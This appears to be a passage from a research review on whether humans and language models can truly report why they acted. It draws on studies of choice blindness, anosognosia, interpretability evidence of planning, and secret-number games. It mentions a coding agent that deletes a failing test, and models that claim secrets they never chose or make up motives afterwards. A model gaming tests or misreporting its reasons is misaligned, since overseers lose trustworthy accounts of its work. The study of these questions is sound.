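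When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could say that it had stayed still. So they could see the hand and notice when an expected movement failed to happen, and their false reports depended on their own intention. Patients who knew they were paralysed did not make this mistake.

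Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *‘Moving’ a paralysed hand*, looked for an effect of the intention to move that did not depend on what patients said. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The researchers blindfolded participants and asked them to draw lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left. If patients with anosognosia were really planning circles with a paralysed hand, their healthy hand should draw ovals too.

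All three patients with anosognosia showed this effect, and it was similar in size to that in ten healthy people. On a scale from 0 to 4, these patients rated the left hand's performance at 3 or 4, while the examiner rated it at 0. Five patients who knew they were paralysed drew no ovals, and neither did two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it. When participants only imagined drawing circles with the left hand, no group showed a significant effect, so imagining the movement was evidently not enough to produce it.

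Lorenzo Pia and colleagues found a similar effect on timing. The healthy hand took longer to reach an easy target when the paralysed hand was supposed to be reaching for a difficult one. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou also describe an experiment in which patients said how they would grip a handle with the paralysed hand. Eight patients with anosognosia were about as accurate as ten patients without it, with roughly 80% of their answers matching the grip they would have used. The ability to plan the movement therefore doesn't by itself distinguish patients who deny their paralysis from those who don't.

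The drawing experiment doesn't show whether the intention produces the false belief or the belief produces the intention. Garbarini and colleagues point out that patients who know they are paralysed may not try to move the hand. The false belief could therefore be sustaining the intention. The rubber-hand experiment helps separate these possibilities, because the same patients were more likely to give a false report when they had just intended to move, whatever they believed about their arm in general. Both experiments tested very few patients, though, and Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, caution that not everyone with anosognosia feels that the paralysed limb moves.

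A surviving intention can explain why a patient says "I moved it" just after trying, but not why she still thinks she can walk after several falls, or why some patients insist that the paralysed arm belongs to someone else. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* proposes that such patients are unaware of their condition because the damaged right hemisphere is disconnected from the left-hemisphere interpreter. This would make the condition similar to the split-brain cases. But an earlier disconnection theory failed when researchers tested it, and disconnection alone would not explain why the false reports in the rubber-hand experiment depended on who was supposed to move the hand.

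Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a woman who regained awareness of her paralysis as soon as she watched a video of herself failing to reach with her left hand. The change was permanent. The video showed her the arm from the outside, when she was not trying to move it, so no current intention competed with what she saw. She later said that she had kept hoping she could move, which suggests that emotion also played some part. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that video feedback has helped other patients, although results vary widely.

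### Producing an intention with an electrode

Stimulating the brain can make people believe they have moved when they have not. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Weak stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had done so, but recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One man felt a desire to lick his lips and, after stronger stimulation, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" (Yong, 2009, *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*).

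Stimulating the premotor cortex had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, then told the surgeons that he had felt nothing. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* later tested patients who were already moving a hand deliberately. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that they had stopped. This supports Berti's view that damage to the premotor cortex can prevent people from noticing what their bodies are doing.

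The patients who wanted to move did not have a prior intention in the full sense, because the state they described did not lead to an action. But like the patients in the 1991 study, they felt an intention without any movement to infer it from. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou contrast two theories of how people come to feel that they caused an action. In one, people infer it afterwards to explain what happened. In the other, the feeling comes from preparing to move. The stimulation results and the anosognosia experiments favour the second theory for the sense of having moved, while PS's explanation for standing up fits the first.

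Even a true report of an intention may not identify its cause. The man who wanted to lick his lips was presumably right about what he wanted, but he could not have known from the desire alone that an electrode had produced it.

### Three separations

Choice blindness, anosognosia and the split-brain cases show different ways a person's account of an action can be wrong. They cannot show that language models fail in the same ways, because models lack human brains and bodies, but they do suggest what to test for. The corresponding failures also need different checks. An investigator can catch a false report of a completed step by looking at what the agent did, just as the paralysed woman's error was clear from the video. The same kind of record would not expose PS's mistake, because he really did stand up, so the investigator would need to know about the command.

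| Human case | What the account follows | What the account misses | Failure to look for in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice blindness | The outcome the person is shown | The original intention, although prompting can often help the person recall it | Explaining an action from the transcript, even if someone else wrote that part |
| Anosognosia for hemiplegia | The intention to move | The outcome, because the arm stayed still | Reporting a planned step as done |
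| Split brain | The visible action and general knowledge | The intention, which the part that speaks never had if the two hemispheres act separately | One process explaining what another process did |

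## Do healthy people know their own reasons better than observers do?

When healthy people deliberately weigh their options, they can usually say what mattered to them more accurately than an observer who has studied their choices. They do much worse with influences they would never have counted as reasons, such as where an item sat on a table. The best-known early studies focused on such influences, but psychologists drew much broader conclusions from the results.

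### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson proposed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. They asked 52 people which of several identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

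In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning a relevant pair doubled the average rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some were probably right, since at these rates about half of the students who gave an expected answer after learning a relevant pair would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

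People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning about how they got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord. This had helped nobody solve the problem, but all of them credited it rather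 than the swinging cord.

For their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in general.

### Comparing people with observers

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour using theories about what usually causes what. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. Her explanation may well be correct, but an outsider with the same theory could have given it.

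Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows therefore compared people's reports with observers' guesses. They asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Different versions included or left out certain facts, such as that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers read no file and only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

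Nisbett and Bellows calculated each factor's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had been exposed to it with those of readers who had not. They then measured how closely the reports followed these effects, using a correlation in which 1 would mean that the two followed the same pattern perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
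|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers scored 0.94 for intelligence, and observers who had never seen the file scored 0.98. Both groups presumably knew that people treat good academic results as a sign of intelligence, so the readers could have scored well without knowing their own reasons. On the other three ratings, observers were about as inaccurate as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description of the situation.

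They accepted that people know far more than observers about their own sensations, plans and focus of attention, and that a person may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. But they doubted that people have access to the process that leads from such states to behaviour. On their view, someone could know better than anyone else what she was about to do and still have no special insight into why.

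### Rationalization after the fact

If people don't observe the causes of their behaviour, they may construct reasons that fit it afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually arrive at moral reasons this way. In his account, a quick intuition produces the judgement, and people then reason to defend it, much as a lawyer defends a client. Haidt and his colleagues had asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and suffer no harm. Most people condemned them and mentioned dangers such as inbreeding. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many kept their verdict but admitted they couldn't explain it.

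People who keep a judgement after losing the argument for it may still have based it partly on that argument. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow, so the risk of harm may have been their real reason.

Emily Pronin's work on the "introspection illusion", people's tendency to put too much weight on their own introspection, helps explain why they trust their own explanations so much. In experiments she published with Matthew Kugler in 2007, people relied mainly on their thoughts to judge whether they were biased, but gave less weight to other people's thoughts when judging them. They rated others as more biased than themselves even when they had access to those people's thoughts. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much unconscious processes affect judgement.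 A manager who honestly reports finding no prejudice in her thoughts may still be prejudiced, because prejudice need not produce conscious thoughts.

Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often guide behaviour without any calculation of costs and benefits, but they can still carry good information. A person can make that information available to deliberate reasoning by working out what beliefs and goals would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them. Suppose a woman always crosses the street before a certain house, a habit she formed after a dog there snapped at her years ago. When asked why, she says the dog is dangerous. She did not think about the dog before crossing, so her answer is false as an account of her thinking, but the belief may be true, and it could help her decide where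 to walk with her child.

Cushman proposes a purpose for rationalization but does not establish how often people do it. The argument also depends on the underlying process having learned something worth extracting. Roberto, who took the right-hand stockings because of their position, learns nothing useful by deciding that they are brighter.

### Problems with the early evidence

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller argued that the theory was impossible to falsify, that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that their definition of causality ruled out access to those processes from the start. Smith and Miller also criticized the statistics in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes.

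Averages can hide that kind of access. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and all the readers described their own reactions correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match both averages without knowing anything about any individual reader. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so readers could not compare their own reactions to different versions.

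A tie between people and observers is also difficult to interpret. A reader could give the same answer as an observer because she remembered that academic results had impressed her and the observer guessed that they would. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that treating this similarity as evidence against access confounds the test. They also thought participants might have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. By 1987 the psychologist Peter White had concluded that the original proposal was untestable, partly because nobody could assume a simple relationship between access and accuracy. Johansson and colleagues say this line of research stalled, which was one reason they developed their choice-blindness experiments. A comparison with observers is most informative when a person's reasons differ from what an outsider would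 expect.

The stocking study has a further problem, which Smith and Miller raised and Newell and Shanks develop in their 2014 review *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers tend to examine items from left to right. When all the pairs are identical, a shopper who prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before will end up with the last one. Position determined the order in which she compared the stockings, but she was judging them on quality, as she said. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a different apartment each day and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

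If Roberto chose this way, he was right to say that he was judging quality, but wrong that his pair was better. Position still affected his choice, because he would have taken another pair if the experimenter had rearranged them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. That defends Roberto's introspection, but an investigator who wants to know what would have changed his choice still needs to know about position. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask participants whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so their experiment can't show how much of the process people could have reported.

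Newell and Shanks also cite studies from the 1980s in which people predicted the influences on their own judgements better than observers did. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Other researchers disagreed, including Sher and Winkielman (2014), who replied that the review understated the evidence for such influences.

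### Do people know how they weighed their options?

Another way to test self-knowledge is to have someone make many choices, calculate from them how much weight she gave each consideration, and compare those weights with the ones she reports. Early studies found poor agreement. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the correlation was only 0.34. But Newell and Shanks point out that researchers often asked for the weights only once, after a long series of judgements. When people rated their reliance on each piece of information as they went along, their ratings correlated strongly with the calculated weights.

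People may also be better at recognizing how they decide than at describing it. In a study published in 2000, doctors looked at charts showing how they and 11 colleagues had weighed information about hypothetical patients ten months earlier. When asked to pick the three charts closest to their own approach, they included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with a comparison against observers. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option was listed with nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined them.

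In the standard model of such choices, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives to it. The person tends to choose the option with the higher V. Morris and colleagues searched for the weights that best explained each person's choices. They also allowed for three shortcuts, which were to consider only one attribute, to give equal weight to every attribute that counts, or to note which option is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but only 40% of these participants did.

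The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Excluding everyone who used this shortcut, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

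Morris and colleagues then showed each observer all the choices one original participant had made. These observers had far more information than those in the 1977 experiment, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, which they had not done for the original participants. Even so, the observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. For homes, participants' own reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the calculated weights as observers' reports did, and for films about five times as much.

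These results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision researchers and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and calculated weights. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

Participants may have been more accurate than observers because they already knew things about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, and not because they had direct access to the decision process. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers with backgrounds similar to the participant's were no more accurate than other observers. They propose a stricter test that would use a subtle visual cue to change how someone chooses, then check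 whether that person can report the change.

The setting also favoured self-knowledge, because the attributes were laid out in a table and the instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. That instruction may have mattered. *Invisible gorillas in the mind* (Morris, 2021) had suggested that people can overlook their own mental processes for lack of attention, as they overlook things in plain sight. The findings are therefore compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson observed. A person comparing two kitchens has a reason in mind that she can later report, but someone who says "Tide" may never have considered whether a word pair brought it to mind. Even a correct weight explains only part of a choice, since a participant can know that size mattered twice as much to her as the kitchen without knowing how she came to care so much about size.

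### What is someone doing when she explains herself?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where such explanations come from, and their theories have different implications for when to believe them. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says it was because the applicant lacked experience.

If people have direct access to their reasons, the manager can report what she was weighing because she still has some of that information. Her account deserves most trust if she considered the applicant's experience deliberately and someone asks her soon afterwards. It deserves less if she decided at a glance, because she may have had no considered reason to report. The direct-access theory also predicts that her account should change when her reasons change, even if everything an observer can see stays the same.

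Peter Carruthers rejects direct access of this kind. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about their own decisions and judgements by interpreting themselves, using the same mental abilities they use to understand others. But they have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and feelings. The manager may remember saying "too junior" to herself as she read the application, which nobody else could have heard. Carruthers can therefore accept that people often outperform observers, so the results from Morris and colleagues don't refute him. On his theory, the manager often has better evidence than an observer but can still misread it. Her account adds little if she has only the rejected application to go on, because a colleague could interpret that just as well.

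On a third view, an explanation is partly a commitment. Victoria McGeer argues that people have authority about their own minds largely because they can make their behaviour fit what they say about themselves. Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin argue similarly in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) that people shape their minds by interpreting them. When the manager says she rejected the applicant for lack of experience, she gives her colleagues a standard to hold her to. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next week, they can fairly ask her to explain herself or change her decision.

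A false explanation can therefore become a good guide to what she does later, provided she remembers it and can act on it. To decide whether to rely on it, her colleagues should look at how well she has kept to such explanations in the past. But even applying the standard consistently from then on won't establish why she turned down the first applicant.

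## Does a language model have an intention before it acts?

A language model sometimes has an intention before it acts. In several experiments, researchers have found activations that represent a word well before the model writes it and help cause the model to write it. In other experiments, a model claimed to have made a choice when nothing in it had determined which option it would take. Researchers can distinguish these cases more clearly in models than in people because they can record a model's activations before it acts, change them, and rerun the same case as often as they like.

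### From text to the next token

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how a standard language model produces each token. The text so far determines the model's activations, which determine a score for every possible next token. Software then picks either the token with the highest score or one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.

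Suppose a travel assistant has written "I recommend the", and its scores give "train" a 60% chance and "bus" a 40% chance. The software then picks the next word at random according to these chances, choosing "train" in one run and "bus" in another. Both runs had the same text, and therefore the same activations, until that pick, so the second run can't have contained an intention to recommend the bus that was missing from the first. Both contained a moderate lean towards the train, and the difference came from a random number that the software generated outside the network.

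A model can use information from the activations behind a token after it has written that token. At each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers from the activations, called keys and values, and the software stores both. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter and mixes in their values, a step called attention. If a model works out a rhyme at the end of one line of a poem, it can use that result while writing the next line or answering a question about the poem.

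*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by the researcher vgel, shows that these stored results can carry information that the text does not. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a message and a scripted reply, vgel added a pattern representing "cat" to its activations, then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the pattern, so only the stored results could change the answer. With a short prompt, the pattern raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. When the prompt also explained how earlier states stay available to a model, the pattern raised the probability from 0.8% to 53%. It did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

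Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that in ordinary use, when nobody adds patterns to a model's activations, the keys and values follow entirely from the text and the model's fixed weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chance enters only when the software picks a token. The model can still have a plan that doesn't appear in the words, because it may work out something from the text that a reader would not. But if the text leaves a choice open and the model hasn't written down which option it took, the keys and values can't contain a choice that differs from one run to the next.

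### Working out a word in advance

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyming poetry. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example from that study, in which the model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic team broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that each stand for a recognizable concept. Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

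The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for another word, which changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the added word appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the intervention worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features therefore qualify as a prior intention. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

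Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a general test. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", the model must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Switching off such features made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them where the model had made a mistake made "an" more likely.

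The same model planned much less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its features for one rhyme with features for another at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But even though it had settled on a rhyme sound, the words it wrote before the rhyme did not suit the new sound any better than the original words did.

A model can also represent a coming word without that representation affecting what it writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked in the largest model tested from each of three families. Ma and Rui then swapped in the line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because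 those models continued to draw on the rhyming word in the first line. Judged by the probes alone, all three models would have seemed to have a plan at the line break.

Jacopin found something similar in two much smaller models. Altering their features had an effect at the last token before the rhyming word but not at the line break. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used simpler methods to change upcoming rhymes and answers in many models. Planning seems to vary with the model and the task. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increases with model size, so its weakness in a model with 14 billion parameters is little evidence about the far larger models that people now use as agents.

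### Predictable answers

Activations can also reveal features of a whole answer before it begins. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations at the end of a prompt to predict what would follow. The probes did better than chance at predicting the answer's length, which animal would appear in a story, and which multiple-choice option the model would select after explaining its reasoning. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained as assistants largely settle on a topic before their first word.

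The multiple-choice result matters when an explanation comes before an answer, because if the activations already point to option B, the model may be writing the explanation partly to reach B. Dong and colleagues did not test this, and they leave open whether the activations they read help produce the answer. Hanna and Ameisen object that prediction alone is weak evidence of planning. A probe could predict the later output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program does no planning.

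Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in advance. The models did much worse than the probes. So even when a model's activations contain information about a coming action, the model may be unable to report it.

### The secret number

Shkolnikov studied a case in which a model seems to have made a choice but has not. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". After some yes-or-no questions, he asked which option they had chosen.

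Every run of the game had the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time. It can't have picked option 3 in one run and option 7 in another by that point. It could have settled on the same option in every run, but then its later answers should have agreed, and they were spread across all ten options. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence that the model had made the choice earlier.

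Shkolnikov's other conditions count against the possibility that the model did pick a number but lost track of it during the later questions. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another condition, the software drew an answer at random and put it into the conversation, and the model stuck to that answer in about 99% of cases. Both models could therefore keep a secret choice through the same game when they were given one.

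These results also change the interpretation of an earlier experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model secretly pick a number from a list while another tried to guess it. When they asked the first model for its number at different points in the game, its answers changed, which they took as a sign that its belief about the number was drifting. Shkolnikov saw similar changes when no number had been set and almost none when one had, so the models in the earlier study may have had no belief that could drift.

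A language model can play a number-guessing game convincingly for a while without having picked a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and to score their guesses. In all five games, it claimed to have a number but contradicted itself. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the guesser offered that number, ChatGPT said that only two of its digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT said in one game that it had forgotten. In the other four, it named a number that contradicted most of its answers.

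Consistent answers would not have proved that it had a number either. There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers, because the first digit can't be zero. At each guess, a host with no number could pick at random one of the numbers that still fit all the previous answers and score the guess against that number. The host would never contradict itself, and the guesser couldn't tell from the answers whether the host had fixed a number at the start. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, games against either kind of host took 5.92 guesses on average.

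A model may also admit that it has no secret. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, show a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had thought of a seven-letter word. When the user paused the game and asked for honesty, the model replied that no word was written anywhere in the conversation. That conclusion was sound, but the user could have reached it by reading the conversation, so it doesn't show that the model examined its earlier state and found no word there.

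### Why did you choose 7?

Once a model has answered "7", that answer is part of the text it works from when the user asks why it chose 7. Shkolnikov found that explanations followed whichever option the draw had produced, so the model would have explained choosing 3 if the draw had produced 3.

Some of what the model says may still be true. It might say that 7 feels like a random number to many people, which could help explain why 7 had a higher score than 3. But the scores were the same in every run, so they can't explain why this run produced 7 and another produced 3. The random draw caused that difference, not any reason the model could give, so the model has to build any account of why it picked 7 over 3 on this occasion afterwards.

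This differs from choice blindness, in which people had made a choice and could often recall it with help. The model had made no choice before it was asked, so careful questioning could not uncover one.

In another version, Shkolnikov added a reason to the instructions, telling the model that it had chosen option 8 because the option was even-numbered. The model later repeated that reason. A model can therefore report a reason that is in its context, but so could anyone who read the instructions.

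Always taking the highest-scoring token removes the random draw, so the model might answer "7" every time. This would not show that it had chosen 7 earlier. The answer still comes from the state the model reached after reading the question, and a differently worded question might have led to another number. To show that the model had already chosen 7, a researcher would need to find a representation of 7 in the earlier activations and show that changing it changes the answer.

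The same problem can arise for the coding agent that deletes a failing test. Suppose its scores only slightly favour deleting the test over repairing the code, and the draw selects deletion. The agent might correctly name the instruction that made deletion more likely, but it would be wrong to say that it had firmly decided to delete the test. Rerunning the case from the same point would show how often it repairs the code instead.

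### When the link is cut

An earlier plan stays available only as long as the model works from the same text. Several common features of AI products change that text between an action and a question about it.

If a model wrote a secret number in its reasoning trace, that would be a real choice, but whether the trace stays in the context for the next turn depends on the system. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those lines, but not for older ones. Developers can also remove the reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the model will not have access to it if they do. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe similar differences among OpenAI's interfaces, and note that OpenAI has not documented how its voice product handles earlier reasoning.

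Removing a reasoning trace also changes the model's activations for everything after it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context editing*, clearing earlier reasoning makes the stored results unusable from that point on. The system has to recompute everything that followed, including the action, from text without the reasoning. Suppose an agent reasons that a file is a duplicate, deletes it, and then loses the trace. When the user asks why, the model still has activations for the delete command, but they now come from a conversation in which the command directly follows the user's request. They may represent a different reason or none.

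Long tasks create a similar problem. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. The model then computes new activations from the summary. If the summary contains the claim that the agent deleted the file to save space, the model may repeat it confidently even if it is wrong. If the summary omits the reason, the model can infer it only from the action and its general knowledge.

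A new session normally starts without the old conversation. Some products save notes about the user, but Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that these notes are meant for facts and preferences, and ChatGPT's notes did not help it remember a number. Restoring the old conversation word for word can restore access to the earlier plan, since the same model computes the same activations from the same text. A fresh copy of the model would then have as much access to the plan as the copy that acted. Pasting the conversation into a message is less reliable because the surrounding text changes and the model's old words appear as part of the user's message.

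Sometimes the user asks a different model from the one that acted. A company may switch models partway through a conversation, or a main agent may pass a job to a sub-agent and receive only the result. If the user asks the main agent why the sub-agent changed a file, the main agent can make a sensible guess from the result, much as the speaking half of PS's brain did when he was asked why he stood up. Giving the main agent the sub-agent's full transcript would help, but a different model would still compute its own activations from that transcript, and these might not contain the sub-agent's plan.

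### Is a plan an intention?

Calling any of these activations an intention may seem too generous. A person who intends to catch the 8:15 train has usually made up their mind, arranges other plans around it, and would feel some pressure to explain a change of mind. The "rabbit" features stayed active for one line of verse, and the experiments don't show that the model cared about rabbits or was aware of having a plan.

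Shkolnikov raises a related doubt about whether a model's aims are its own. He defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and argues that the experiments he reviewed do not establish this, because the objective could have come from the prompt or from training. But a state can guide an action regardless of where its aim came from. For example, an employee who plans to send a letter at her manager's request still intends to send it.

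The narrower meaning is enough for judging a model's account of an action. To check a model's statement that "I was going to write 'rabbit'", an investigator needs to know whether a state before the action represented that word and helped produce the action. The statement is false if there was no such state, whatever one's view of machine minds. If there was one, the statement could be true, but the model might still have arrived at it by rereading the poem.

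The narrower meaning also limits what follows from the evidence. The experiments mostly concern a single word or the general shape of one answer, and a plan to write "rabbit" does not include an explanation of why the model chose that word over "habit". An agent that works for hours usually relies on goals in its instructions and notes. Those goals may well guide what it does, but a person can read them there too.

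## Do models notice when a choice or word credited to them is not theirs?

Language models sometimes notice, mostly when the planted text looks odd and somebody asks about it. If nobody asks, they almost never say that someone else wrote part of their output. They are more likely to continue from the planted text, correct it as if it were their own mistake, or make up a motive for it. The experiments show that a model can often catch a false claim about its earlier choice by rereading the conversation, so catching one is not evidence that it remembers choosing.

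### People who judge AI answers

AI companies train models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to make 20 such judgements each. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

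Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91%, close to the rate in the 2005 face experiment. Of the 50 people, 39 never objected. One participant picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by an association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

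Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped answer in this way. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match with either, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine participants raised no objection during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so people may have suspected some of the "missed" swaps without saying so.

Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between. Participants agreed with earlier annotators on the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

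### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

Wu gave fifteen language models a similar task. Each model read two answers, chose one and explained why. If it chose B, Wu might reply, "Great, so you preferred Response A," and ask what made A stronger. Wu tested each model on 200 pairs of answers. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

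In one example, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a choice it had not made. It first chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it described A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

The models had a much easier task than the human participants, who could no longer see what they had chosen. Each model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation, so the model, or anyone else reading it, could catch the false claim by comparing "Choice: B" with "you preferred Response A". Success shows that the model read its earlier text and would correct the user, but not that it retained anything of the state that had produced the choice.

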